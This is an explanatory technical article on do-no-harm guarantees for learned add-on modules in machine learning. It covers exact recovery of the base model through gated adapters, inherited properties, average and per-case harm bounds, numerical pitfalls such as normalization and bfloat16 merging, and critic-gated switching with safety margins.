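# Do-no-harm guarantees for learned add-on modules: recovering the base policy and what it costs in gains

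## The base policy, the module and four meanings of "no harm"

A do-no-harm guarantee is a claim about what happens when engineers add a learned component to a system that already works, such as a robot controller, a rule for assigning medical treatment or a large neural network in commercial use. The system's owners want the gains from learning and some assurance that the addition will not leave them worse off. Often the assurance is that switching the addition off restores the old system. Some designs come with a proof of this, but the proof does not cover the system with the addition switched on, which is how the owners intend to use it. Stronger assurances exist under similar names, and they cover quite different things.

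### Policies, returns and critics

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. The *state* is the situation at a given step, the *action* is what the program does next, and a *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. For a controller that balances a pendulum, the state is the rod's angle and speed, and the action is the torque at the joint.

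The *return* is the total reward that a policy collects over a task. In long tasks, researchers usually give later rewards less weight, using a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts about 36% as much as an immediate one. Since both the environment and the policy can involve chance, theorists mostly compare expected returns, which are averages over many runs. A *critic* is a learned estimate of the return that follows from an action in a state. Some designs use a critic to decide when the learned component may act, so errors in the critic can make the system less safe.

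### Base, module and wrapper

The *base policy* is the existing, trusted rule. The *module* is the learned component that engineers add to improve it. The *wrapper* is the code around both that determines the system's final output. The *gate* is the part of the wrapper that allows or blocks the module.

In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), the base is a hand-engineered controller and the module is a neural network. The wrapper has no gate and simply adds their outputs at every step, so the network's output is a *residual*, a learned correction to the base's action. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) starts from a frozen two-billion-parameter model that turns text, images and video into vectors for search. The modules are stacks of small networks attached to each of the model's 28 layers, one stack for audio and another for thermal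 images. Each stack runs only while the system is processing its own kind of input.

Papers use different names for the base and the module, and some of these names conflict. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) calls them the "baseline controller" and the "advanced controller". *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) uses "base policy" for the learned component and "fallback policy" for the trusted one, so its fallback policy is the base in the sense just given.

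The arrangement is older than deep learning. According to the presentation *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, control engineers at Carnegie Mellon, including Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto, worked in the 1990s and 2000s on the Simplex framework, which pairs a complex controller with a simpler backup that can take over. Sha published a paper on the architecture in 2001, and Crenshaw (2008) later described it as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. In reinforcement learning, *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) showed that switching entirely to a policy that looks better on approximate estimates can make performance significantly worse, and proposed mixing a little of the new policy into the old one instead. The goal of *safe policy improvement*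 is to use recorded data to train a new policy that, with high probability, performs at least as well as the policy that produced the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) credits this line of work to Thomas (2015) and Petrik and colleagues (2016). Residual learning dates from 2018, when *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues) and the robot-control paper above both kept an imperfect controller in place and trained a correction on top of it.

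### A running example

Suppose a system handles 100 cases, each of which ends in success or failure. The base policy alone succeeds in 70. The module, when it acts, turns 15 of the base policy's failures into successes and 5 of its successes into failures. A perfect gate would let the module act in the 15 cases where it helps and block it in the 5 where it hurts.

| Number of cases | Module always off | Module always on | Perfect gate |
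|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | success | success | success |
| 5 | success | failure | success |
| 15 | failure | success | success |
| 15 | failure | failure | failure |
| **Successes in 100** | **70** | **80** | **85** |

The *harm rate* is the share of cases that end worse with the module than with the base alone. It is 5% with the module always on and zero in the other two columns. Real gates are imperfect and can block gains as well as losses. A gate that blocks all 5 losses but also 10 of the 15 gains leaves the system at 75 successes. No case ends worse than with the base alone, but the system has fewer successes than it would with no gate.

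### Four promises

**Exact recovery** means that with the module off, the system's output equals the base's output on every input, bit for bit. Tonmoy and colleagues prove a strict version of this, in which the extended model performs the same operations as the original, on the same weights and in the same order, for any input that leaves every gate closed, however long the modules have trained. A company that has indexed its documents with the old model can therefore keep using the stored vectors.

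*Identity at initialization*, a similar but weaker property, means that the module changes nothing before training starts, usually because the weights in its last layer all start at zero. Tonmoy and colleagues point out that it holds for all inputs but only temporarily, while their exact preservation is permanent but limited to inputs that no module claims.

Neither property constrains the system while a trained module is on, so performance can differ between the on and off states, as it does with the thermal module. Turning the module on raises the share of searches that return the right caption for a thermal image among the first ten results from 22.4% to about 78%. But the original model could already detect people in thermal images by treating them as ordinary pictures, with 95.4% accuracy on the test set that Tonmoy and colleagues use. With the module on, accuracy in three training runs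 was 94.1%, 94.3% and 91.8%. Tonmoy and colleagues describe this as no degradation and note that the figure lies outside the preservation guarantee. The drop is small, but the proof would still hold if accuracy had fallen to 50%. They also argue that the base has no thermal interface and so no thermal behaviour to lose, which seems inconsistent with its 95.4% accuracy.

**Inheritance of a property.** The combined system keeps some specific property that the base has, such as reaching a goal or staying within limits. Malaniya and colleagues build a wrapper that hands each step either to the learned policy or to the trusted one. They prove that if the trusted policy reaches a target region, from any starting state, with probability at least 1 − ε, then so does the combination, provided the critic's estimates have an upper limit. Reward does not appear in that property, and neither does speed.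 Their definition concerns the limit as time goes to infinity, so a robot that arrives after an hour satisfies it as well as one that arrives in a minute. (They derive bounds on arrival time separately, from a stronger assumption about the trusted policy.)

An equal probability of success also doesn't mean success in the same cases. Suppose the base policy reaches its goal in 70 runs out of 100, and a module turns 15 of the failures into successes and 15 of the successes into failures. The combination still reaches the goal in 70 runs, so it has inherited the property, but its harm rate is 15%.

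Limits on bad behaviour work in much the same way. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe policy to decide how far an untested policy may depart from it, and bounds the expected rate of constraint violations at a level the user sets. In the paper's example of a language model answering medical questions, the constraint concerns false claims and the objective is helpfulness, which the bound does not cover.

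"No harm" can have a still narrower meaning, which covers an upper bound on the error but not the error itself. In *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a baseline method and a learned method each reconstruct an unknown quantity from measurements and provide a certificate, which is an upper bound on their own error. A selector accepts the learned answer only if its certificate is no larger than the baseline's plus a set slack. If the baseline has a certificate of 10 and a true error of 2, while the learned method has a certificate of 9 and a true error of 8, the selector can accept the learned answer and still satisfy the no-harm guarantee, even though the true error is four times as large.

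**Average return no worse than the base** is the guarantee of safe policy improvement. It is the natural one for many purposes, since a module is usually added to raise an average. With the module always on, the running example meets it, scoring 80 against the base's 70, although 5 cases end worse. The number of losses cannot be determined from the totals, since ten rescues and no losses would also give 70 and 80, as would thirty rescues and twenty losses.

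A no-harm guarantee can hold in every state without protecting every individual. Nadjahi and colleagues define a policy improvement as one whose expected return is at least the base policy's in every state, which is much stronger than requiring improvement from the starting state alone. But expected return is an average, and two patients with identical records count as being in the same state. One may lose as much as the other gains without lowering that average.

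*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example with four patients who each receive surgery or medication at two successive steps. Surgery at both steps produces the highest total outcome, 30, with an average harm rate of 1/2 relative to medication. Surgery followed by medication produces 29 and halves the harm rate to 1/4. A method that ranks policies by average return alone would still select surgery at both steps.

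**No individual case made worse.** *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) motivates this promise with an intervention that benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Treating everyone would improve the average outcome, but a decision-maker who applies "do no harm" to each person would find it unacceptable.

In their formal version, each person has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and harm occurs when the policy assigns the treatment to someone who would have done better without it. They limit the probability of harm to a level the user chooses, so a 5% limit allows at most 50 expected harms among 1,000 new people. This is weaker than the literal wording, which would require a harm rate of zero. The weakening is understandable because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person.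 If a patient has had surgery, for example, we can't observe what medication would have done. This also makes a table like the one above hard to fill in with real data.

If no case ends with a lower return than the base policy would have given it, the average cannot be lower either, so a guarantee for every individual case implies a guarantee for the average. The counterexamples show that a guarantee for the average does not imply one for every case. Exact recovery protects only the individual cases in which the module stays off.

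### Three kinds of slack

Guarantees of this sort nearly always contain an allowance for falling short, and the size of the allowance can matter more than the headline. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, write the requirement on average return with two allowances in it:

P( return of new policy ≥ return of base − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

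The *failure probability* δ (delta) is the chance, given the recorded data, that the comparison with the base comes out wrong. Such errors are possible because recorded data never determine the environment completely. Setting δ = 0.05 allows a 5% chance that the new policy as a whole falls short of the base by more than ζ, which is easily misread as "at most 5% of cases suffer". The inequality puts no limit on the size of that shortfall.

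The *permitted loss* ζ (zeta) is an amount of return. In the running example, with a ζ of 3 successes per hundred, a policy that succeeds in 67 cases, three fewer than the base, would still count as a safe improvement. A smaller ζ takes more data. Laroche and colleagues start from a known sufficient condition on how often each action must appear in the records for each state. The required count grows with 1/ζ², so halving the permitted loss quadruples it.

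The *permitted fraction* α (alpha) applies to systems that learn while in use. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. They require total reward up to every time t to be at least (1 − α) times what the default choice would have earned by then. This minimum is a *performance floor*. For a base that succeeds 70 times in 100, α = 0.1 puts the floor at 63 successes after a hundred cases. Because the floor applies at every time t, the learner cannot fail heavily at the start and make up for it later. If the base would have had 7 successes in the first ten cases, the floor is already 6.3. The permitted shortfall grows with the base's accumulated reward, whereas ζ stays fixed. The allowances can also combine, since the floor in one version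 of the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ.

Notation varies between papers. Jin and Egami use α for the limit on the harm rate, Prinster and colleagues use it for the tolerated level of constraint violation, and Kakade and Langford use it for the weight of the new policy in the mixture. An α of 0.1 can therefore cost the website company up to a tenth of its revenue, while in Jin and Egami's setting it allows harm to up to one person in ten.

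## Designs that return the base output exactly when switched off

Engineers can often prove exact recovery by reading the code, without data or assumptions about the environment. The proof depends on how the module connects to the base, and designs with nearly identical formulas can differ in whether they can still return the base output after training.

### Ways to attach a module

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, the *hidden state* h, and passes on a new one. An *adapter* is a small trainable network A placed after a layer, and in the simplest design the wrapper adds its output to the hidden state:

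h′ = h + A(h)

This is a residual in the same sense as a correction to a robot's action, which a later section covers. Most adapters are bottlenecks. One matrix, W_down, compresses h to a shorter list, a simple nonlinear function σ acts on each entry, and a second matrix, W_up, expands the result to the original length:

A(h) = W_up σ(W_down h)

With random starting weights, A(h) is not zero, so this sum differs from the base even before training. Setting W_up to zero at the start gives identity at initialization. *AdapterTune* (Khazem, 2026) does this for pretrained image classifiers, and also sets to zero a constant term that its adapters add after W_up. The output stops matching the base at the first update, when W_up becomes nonzero. Khazem uses the zero start mainly for stable training, but even for that purpose the results do not clearly favor it. On a standard set of small photographs,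 the zero start gave less variation between runs, while a small random start gave slightly higher average accuracy.

A second way to start from the base is a learned gate, a single number g that multiplies the adapter's output:

h′ = h + g·A(h)

*CalibHyper* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts such a gate at zero in a system that predicts molecular properties from a few labelled examples. Training then moves the gate away from zero for all inputs at once. Setting it back to zero later restores the base's output if nothing else has changed, but it also turns the module off for every input.

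The last construction skips the adapter entirely for some inputs:

h′ = h + A(h) if g(x) = 1, and h′ = h if g(x) = 0

Here g(x) is a fixed yes-or-no rule about the input x that training does not change. Multiplying A(h) by zero is mathematically equivalent to skipping the add-on, but it can change the output on a computer, where zero times an infinite value gives "not a number" and adding positive zero to negative zero flips a sign bit. Tonmoy and colleagues therefore define their guarantee in terms of a branch that does not run when the add-on is switched off.

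| Construction | Equals the base before training? | Equals the base after training? |
|---|---|---|
| h + A(h), random start | No | No |
| h + A(h), output layer starts at zero | Yes, on all inputs | No |
| h + g·A(h), learned g starts at zero | Yes, on all inputs | Only if someone resets g to zero and the base has not changed |
| Adapter skipped when g(x) = 0 | Yes, where the gate is closed | Yes, where the gate is closed |

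### Frozen weights and changed outputs

Many papers call the base "frozen", which means that training doesn't change its weights. The system's output can still change. If the base computes 2x and an adapter adds 0.1x, the base's weight is still 2 but the system returns 2.1x.

The most common method of this kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It pairs a weight matrix W with two thin trained matrices, B and A, and the layer computes Wx + BAx. As Tonmoy and colleagues point out, the extra term runs on every input, so LoRA preserves the base's parameters but not its computation. The same is true of Khazem's adapters, which follow each of the network's twelve blocks and run on every image. In both cases, removing the additions recovers the original network, but users interact with the modified one.

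Sometimes an add-on is also meant to change the old outputs. Omni-Embed-Audio, by Tonmoy and colleagues, keeps its base's weights frozen and trains LoRA in every layer. The base retrieves text at roughly chance level before training and close to the state of the art afterwards. A guarantee of unchanged text outputs would have prevented that improvement. In Khazem's experiments, the smallest network recognized 44.5% of house-number images when he trained only its final classifier, and 95.3% with adapters inside the layers. Closing a gate on those images would have lost that 50.8-point gain.

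### Modality-gated deep adapters

The most complete example of the skipped branch is the design by Tonmoy and colleagues, which adds audio and thermal images to a frozen search model. The model's hidden states have 2,048 entries for each token (a small unit of input, such as a word fragment). The adapters compress these to 384 entries and then expand them again. The 28 audio adapters have 44.2 million parameters, and a connector that turns sound into 64 tokens the base can process has another 16.4 million. Together, these trained parameters equal about 3% of the base's parameter count.

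The adapters attach through *hooks*, small functions that the software calls after each layer. When a gate is closed, the hook returns the layer's output without doing any adapter arithmetic. Tonmoy and colleagues call the full stack of adapters for one kind of input a *pack*, and prove two propositions about models with several packs.

By Proposition 1, the exact-recovery result from the previous section, the extended model f satisfies f(x) = f_base(x) for any input x that leaves every pack's gate closed. The hooks are the only change to the base, and each closed hook returns its input unchanged, so only the base's computation remains. The proof does not depend on the values of the adapter weights, so training cannot invalidate it.

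Under Proposition 2, if an input opens exactly one gate, the output equals that of a model with only that gate's pack, because the other packs' hooks do nothing. An owner can therefore add the thermal pack without changing any audio result. If an input opened two gates, both packs would add to the same hidden state. Tonmoy and colleagues exclude that case and have not tested it.

Bitwise equality depends on the two models running with the same numerical precision, low-level code and grouping of inputs into batches. When an input opens a gate, the module changes how the model processes the whole input, so if someone submits a recording with a written question, the module affects the question too.

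Recovering the base output also depends on who sets the gate. The software can detect audio inputs by their audio tokens. A thermal image has a single channel, which the system copies three times to fit the base's image format, and nothing in the resulting data distinguishes it from an ordinary picture. The thermal gate opens only because the calling program used the function for thermal images. Tonmoy and colleagues say their method needs no task labels or routing information at inference. That is fair for audio, but for thermal images the choice of function carries the same information as a label would. If a program sent an ordinary photograph through the thermal function by mistake, it would get an altered vector, and this would not violate Proposition 1.

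To guard against such mistakes, the released code stops with an error if a program tries to process an image while the audio gate is open. It has no such check for the thermal gate and relies on the thermal function to close that gate when it finishes.

The gate can also cause incorrect gradients during training. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and recompute them when they calculate the gradients. If the gate is open the first time but closed during the recomputation, the recomputed results leave out the adapters and the gradients are wrong, possibly with no error message. Tonmoy and colleagues keep the gate open for both calculations and include a test for this failure.

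In their other tests, they compared outputs directly. They ran identical text and images through the released model with the hooks attached and then removed, and the largest difference was exactly zero. They then loaded both packs and ran one input of each kind. Text, image and video outputs matched the base, the audio output matched a model with only the audio pack, and the thermal output matched a model with only the thermal pack, again with zero difference. As a control, they compared the thermal output with that of the plain base and found a difference of 0.10, so the zero differences are not due to the packs having no effect.

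Testing one input of each kind seems adequate here, because the proof covers all inputs and the test only has to show that the code does what the proof assumes. The same test would be very thin evidence for a claim about average performance. All of this concerns a single base model, though, and Tonmoy and colleagues say the check would have to be repeated for another base.

### Gains where the guarantee does not apply

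Tonmoy and colleagues trained the system with and without the audio adapters on the same 45,000 audio-caption pairs to measure what the adapters contribute. The adapters raised the share of recordings whose correct caption appeared among the first ten results from 63.1% to 66.5%. Two repetitions with other random seeds gave gains of 4.6 and 5.4 points. Smaller adapters, which compress to 128 entries, gave a gain of 2.5 points.

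A simpler way to protect the base is to keep all new parameters outside its layers. Tonmoy and colleagues cite jina-embeddings-v5-omni, which trains only small connectors in front of a frozen text model, so its text outputs stay the same without a gate. But the model can then use only what the frozen layers can extract from the new inputs. In Tonmoy and colleagues' earlier experiments, enlarging the connector by 11.8 million parameters brought no improvement on held-out data, whereas 14.8 million parameters inside the layers produced the 2.5-point gain. The gate allows new parameters inside the layers while preserving the old outputs.

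Given a caption, the released audio model found the right recording among the first ten results more often than its predecessor, which had no adapters, by 2.2 to 3.6 points across all three test sets. Given a recording, however, it ranked the right caption first 30.2% of the time on the AudioCaps test set, down from 33.2%. (GLAP, a specialist audio system, has a reported score of 54.4%.) Each of these releases comes from a single training run. The text and image outputs are identical to the last bit in the old and new systems.

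For thermal images, the share of searches that put the right caption first rose from 7.1% to about 40%. The pack also helped with a task it had not been trained on, finding the ordinary photograph that matches a thermal image. The share of searches with the right photograph in the first ten results rose from 16.5% to between 33% and 35%. But when Tonmoy and colleagues trained the pack on short class names instead of full descriptions, that share fell to 8.9%, about half of what the base achieves alone.

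Exact recovery holds only where the module is off, so the system loses all of the module's gain on those inputs. In the running example, suppose the gate depends on the type of input and not on whether the module helps. Suppose also that it is closed for 60 of the 100 cases, and that the module's 15 rescues and 5 losses are spread evenly over all 100. The closed gate then blocks 9 rescues and 3 losses, which removes 60% of both the harm and the net gain. With the remaining 6 rescues and 2 losses, the system has 74 successes, compared with 80 when the module is always on, and the harm rate falls from 5% to 2%.

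When a module adds a new kind of input, switching it off for other inputs may give up little, since there is no obvious reason why training on sound would improve text search. Tonmoy and colleagues did not train a version whose adapters run on all inputs, so nobody has measured how much the adapters would help or hurt on text and pictures.

### A gate based on phrases

A module for medical or news text needs a gate that recognizes a subject, and the boundary between subjects is much less clear than the one between sound and text. In *When to Adapt*, Hou and Wang (2026) build a gate from sequences of two or three tokens. During training on a specialized subject, their wrapper records which sequences occur. Four *hash functions*, formulas that each assign a sequence to one of 90,007 numbered slots, determine which slots it marks as occupied. When the system later processes a sequence, the module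 may act only if all four of that sequence's slots are occupied. A learned gate between 0 and 1 then scales the correction, which enters the network at four layers.

Hou and Wang prove that the adapted model is identical to the base before training, because no slot is occupied yet and the wrapper blocks every correction. They say the result holds only at initialization. Once training has filled some slots, an unrelated text can contain a recorded phrase, or a different phrase that maps to an occupied slot.

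About 28% of the tokens in a set of medical exam questions activated a module trained on news, and about 26% of the tokens in news articles activated a medical module. Hou and Wang give an idealized estimate for phrases that did not occur in training. If 10,000 recorded phrases occupy separate slots and the four hash functions are independent, the chance that all four slots for a new phrase are occupied is (10,000/90,007)⁴, or about 0.015%. They attribute the difference between this estimate and the observed rates to phrases shared between subjects and to correlated hash functions.

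Their printed formula suggests that the second problem is worse than correlation. All four functions multiply the tokens by the same constants and differ only by a fixed offset, so two phrases that share a slot under one function share a slot under all four. Checking four slots is then no stricter than checking one. Hou and Wang put the share of occupied slots at about 22% for their default settings. Under the printed formula, a new phrase would have roughly the same chance of getting through, which is much closer to the measured rates than 0.015%. If the code matches the formula, hash functions with different multipliers might make the gate considerably more selective.

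The corrections that get through are small, averaging about 0.08% of the size of the hidden state, but they still change answers. The news module changed 7.55% of the model's answers to the medical questions, 3.80% from right to wrong and 3.75% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell only from 53.65% to 53.60%. The medical module did less damage on news, where it turned 0.36% of answers from right to wrong and 1.79% from wrong to right.

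The module also learns less than an unrestricted one. On a language model with four billion parameters, training the module on news raised accuracy in classifying news from 85.1% to 87.9%, a little over half the gain from LoRA, which reached 90.2%. On a model twice the size, the module raised accuracy from 79.5% to 86.5%, and LoRA reached 90.3%. But LoRA's average on twelve legal tasks fell from 71.9% to 44.7%, while the restricted module scored 72.5%. Most owners would probably accept a smaller gain on news to avoid that drop, although each figure for the larger model comes from one training run.

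It is less clear that the phrase gate is what keeps the score from falling below the base's. The legal average was 72.1% when Hou and Wang removed the check for occupied slots and 71.9% when they disabled the learned gate. Both scores were at the base's level or slightly above it. The small size of the corrections may matter more here than when they are applied.

The system also took about 22% longer per token when writing code, partly because its slot lookup is unoptimized. Tonmoy and colleagues' design adds no arithmetic when its gate is closed.

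### What breaks exactness

If the wrapper applies layer normalization after adding the module's output, a module that outputs zero still replaces the base network's hidden state h with LayerNorm(h). Layer normalization, which many networks use, subtracts the mean of the hidden state and divides by its standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become approximately (−1.22, 0, 1.22).

*A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has this problem. It uses an adapter to carry a frozen diagnosis classifier from one set of hospital records to an older one. The adapter computes LayerNorm(h + W_up ReLU(W_down h)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and W_up starts at zero. As Liu and colleagues note, the adapter's initial output is therefore LayerNorm(h), not h. The trained adapter still reached 92.5% accuracy, while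 the classifier without it scored between 50.1% and 88.7%, depending on which parts of the records it received. Li, Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by normalizing inside the module, before its output reaches the gate.

Batch normalization stores running averages of the values passing through it, and these averages change on every forward pass in training mode, even when the weights are frozen. For example, if the stored mean is 5, the new batch has a mean of 8 and the update rate is 10%, the stored mean becomes 5.3. A module that sends extra inputs through a base with batch normalization can therefore change the base, and comparing only the trained weights won't detect the change. Li, Jin and colleagues need such an extra pass in one configuration, and they switch off the updates while it runs.

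A module that contributes nothing to the sum can still change the base's output if both draw from the same random number generator. Suppose the generator's next values are 0.2 and 0.7. Without the module, the base uses 0.2. If the module draws first, the base gets 0.7. The long-run statistics are the same, but bit-for-bit equality fails. Li, Jin and colleagues therefore assume a fixed random state in their identity result.

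A language model that writes text token by token stores intermediate results from earlier tokens and reuses them. If the module is on for the first hundred tokens and then switched off, the base continues from results that the module altered. Every later step may run the base's exact computation and still produce different text. Similarly, a base controller that takes over a moving robot starts from wherever the module left it. To recover the base's own output, the wrapper has to discard both the stored results and any text written with the module's help, then recompute the results with the module off.

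In some of the molecule experiments by Li, Jin and colleagues, the gate stayed at zero throughout, so the module never affected a prediction, but the rest of the network continued to train. In one of these runs, with 70% of the auxiliary labels hidden, the score peaked at 84.0% and finished at 40.8%, below the 50% that guessing would give.

A related mistake is to treat a missing input as an off switch. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a system to sort news articles using a user's reading history. Its accuracy was 79.4% with the history and 74.5% when they hid it. A separate system trained without any history scored 77.1%, so the gain over a proper base was only 2.3 points, compared with the 4.8 points suggested by hiding the history. Hiding the history does not restore that base, because the trained components still run and have adapted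 to having a history available. Measuring a module's value this way can overstate it by a factor of two.

### Two zeros at the start

A zero output layer and a zero gate each make the module start from the base, and it's tempting to use both for extra safety. The result is a module that never learns. Write the adapter as h′ = h + g·W_up u, where u = σ(W_down h), and let δ be the gradient of the training loss L with respect to h′. Then

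∂L/∂g = δᵀ W_up u = 0, because W_up = 0

∂L/∂W_up = g δ uᵀ = 0, because g = 0

∂L/∂W_down = g [W_upᵀ δ ⊙ σ′(W_down h)] hᵀ = 0, for both reasons

When the gate and the output layer it multiplies entry by entry (⊙) both start at zero, neither receives a gradient. A small change to the gate has no effect because the output it multiplies is zero, and a small change to the output layer has no effect because its output is multiplied by zero. The loss would change only if both changed at once, but a gradient measures the effect of changing each one separately. Since every gradient is zero, a training step leaves the parameters where they were.

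A small example has one gate g, one weight w and the loss (1 − gw)². At g = 0 and w = 0, the loss is 1 and both gradients are zero, so training stops. If g starts at 1 instead, the loss is still 1, but the gradient for w is −2. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 then moves w to 0.2 and reduces the loss to 0.64.

Either the gate or the weights it multiplies must start away from zero. Khazem fixes the multiplier at 1 and starts the output layer at zero. Romanova and colleagues also start the output layer at zero, and they start their gate, tanh(α), at α = 1.5, which lets through about 91% of the signal. Li, Jin and colleagues start with a zero gate and nonzero weights. In their proof, only the gate receives a gradient at the first step, so the adapter weights can't start to learn until the gate has moved.

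The same problem can occur without a gate. Hou and Wang multiply the learned values in their phrase table by a matrix that starts at zero, but they give the table random starting values. If both had started at zero, each would have blocked the other's gradients.

A module stuck at double zero gives the same output as the base on every input, so it passes every test of exact recovery and would look like a success if those were the only tests. It would fail Tonmoy and colleagues' requirement that outputs change when the gate is open.

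### Merged weights and rounding

In the designs so far, the module stays separate and the wrapper can skip it. With LoRA, engineers often *merge* the module into the base weights instead. The product BA has the same shape as W, so they can compute W + BA once and store it in place of W, which avoids the extra work at every later step. After the merge, there is no separate branch to switch off. Recovering the base requires either a saved copy of W or subtracting BA, and rounding can prevent the subtraction from restoring W exactly.

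A computer that keeps three significant decimal digits can't add an update of 0.004 to a weight of 5.00, because it rounds the result, 5.004, back to 5.00 and the update is lost. *Bfloat16*, a common 16-bit format for large models, keeps eight significant binary digits, which is between two and three decimal digits. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0078 apart, so an update of less than half that is lost. Near 0.02, the spacing is about 0.00012, so updates below about 0.00006 are lost.

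Losing small updates matters because they can add up to a large effect. Suppose a layer sums 1,000 inputs, with every input and weight equal to 1, and the module adds 0.003 to each weight. Run as a separate branch, the module adds 3 to the sum, but merged into bfloat16 weights it adds nothing, because each weight rounds back to 1. A mathematically correct merge can therefore lose part of the module's benefit, and performance measured before the merge may not carry over. Doing the addition in higher precision doesn't help if the result is stored in 16 bits.

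Larger updates survive the merge but may not be reversible. With three decimal digits again, adding an update of 0.043 to a weight of 9.98 gives 10.023, which is stored as 10.0. Subtracting the update then gives 9.957, which rounds to 9.96 instead of the original 9.98. A more careful subtraction could not recover the original, because a weight of 9.96 would also have produced 10.0 after the merge. These errors can build up when an operator repeatedly merges one module, subtracts it and merges another, so it is safer to reload the base from an untouched copy and compare the bits.

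Rounding also makes the result of an addition depend on its order. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A merged and an unmerged adapter can therefore produce different outputs even when the merge has lost little. The merged adapter adds the update to the weights before multiplying by the input, while the unmerged one multiplies the input by the weights and the update separately, then adds the results.

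Even an unmerged adapter, or the base alone, can give slightly different results from one run to the next. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the hardware and on how many requests are processed together. The last digits of a result may therefore differ depending on whether a request is processed alone or in a batch. Tonmoy and colleagues include batch composition among their conditions and claim only that the extended model, with its gates closed, is as reproducible as the base. Checking for exact equality one request at a time doesn't test the results users will get if the model serves requests in batches.

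Numerical differences can be as large as the gains under study, at least when they build up over training. Romanova and colleagues repeated a training run with the same random seed in 16-bit arithmetic that was not fully reproducible, and accuracy fell from 74.5% to 73.5%. Tonmoy and colleagues lost about 2 points when they trained with a 4-bit version of the model and tested in 16 bits. That loss is more than half of the 3.4-point gain in their first audio comparison.

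## Choosing at each step between the module and the base

The gates in the previous section turn the module on for a certain kind of input or a recorded phrase, whether or not it would help. A more selective wrapper has the base and the module each propose an action at every step, estimates the outcome of each, and uses the module's action only when it looks better. Some versions of this rule have a proof that the average return can't fall below the base's, but the proof depends on how accurate the estimates are.

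### The rule and the performance difference lemma

In state s, let a_b be the base's proposed action and a_m the module's, and write Q̂(s, a) for the critic's estimate for action a. The wrapper outputs a_m if

Q̂(s, a_m) − Q̂(s, a_b) > τ

and a_b otherwise. The *margin* τ (tau) is the amount by which the module's estimate has to exceed the base's.

A gate like this can make a small mistake at every step, so a guarantee has to cover the accumulated effect. The *performance difference lemma* gives that effect exactly. Kakade and Langford prove it in their 2002 paper, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard (1960). Let V(s) be the base's expected return from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the system takes action a once and the base chooses every action after that. The *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is then the gain or loss from a single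 departure from the base. For any new policy that starts in the same state as the base,

return of new policy − return of base = E[ A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + ⋯ ]

where the states and actions are the ones that occur under the new policy.

The proof starts from the fact that, on average, A(s_t, a_t) equals r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), which is the reward for this step, plus what the base would earn from the next state, minus what it would have earned from this one. We then multiply each step's expression by γ^t and add up the results. The γV(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γV(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. This leaves r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯ − V(s₀), the new policy's return minus the base's.

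For example, suppose γ = 0.95 and the module acts only at steps 0 and 20, each time with an advantage of 0.1. The return rises by 0.1 + 0.36 × 0.1, or about 0.136.

### Choosing the margin

Suppose every estimate Q̂(s, a) is within ε of the true Q(s, a). When the gate opens, the estimated difference exceeds τ. At worst, the critic has overestimated the module's action by ε and underestimated the base's by ε, so the true difference is still greater than τ − 2ε. When the gate stays closed, the base acts and nothing changes. Each step therefore loses at most 2ε − τ, for any margin up to 2ε. Since 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯ = 1/(1 − γ), the lemma limits the total loss to

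(2ε − τ)/(1 − γ)

With no margin, the limit is 2ε/(1 − γ). With τ = 2ε, it is zero. (If the base chooses its actions at random, the argument still works on average, as long as the wrapper draws one base action, compares the module's action with it, and outputs that same base action when the gate is closed.)

The margin also blocks gains. When the gate is closed, the estimated difference is at most τ, but the true difference could be as large as τ + 2ε. With τ = 2ε, the gate can therefore miss any per-step gain up to 4ε. The table shows the trade-off for ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.95.

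| Margin τ | Largest possible loss of return | Largest per-step gain the gate can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.08 |

A loss of 0.8 is large for a critic whose errors never exceed 0.02, and would be most of the return in a task that gives a single reward of 1 for success. The loss reaches this limit only if the critic is wrong in the worst direction at every step, so typical losses should be much smaller. But the limit grows quickly with the length of the task, reaching 4 at γ = 0.99. A margin of 0.04 removes the loss in both cases.

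Missed gains accumulate in the same way. At γ = 0.95, a module whose every action was 0.08 better than the base's would add 1.6 to the return, but a gate with the safe margin might never select it.

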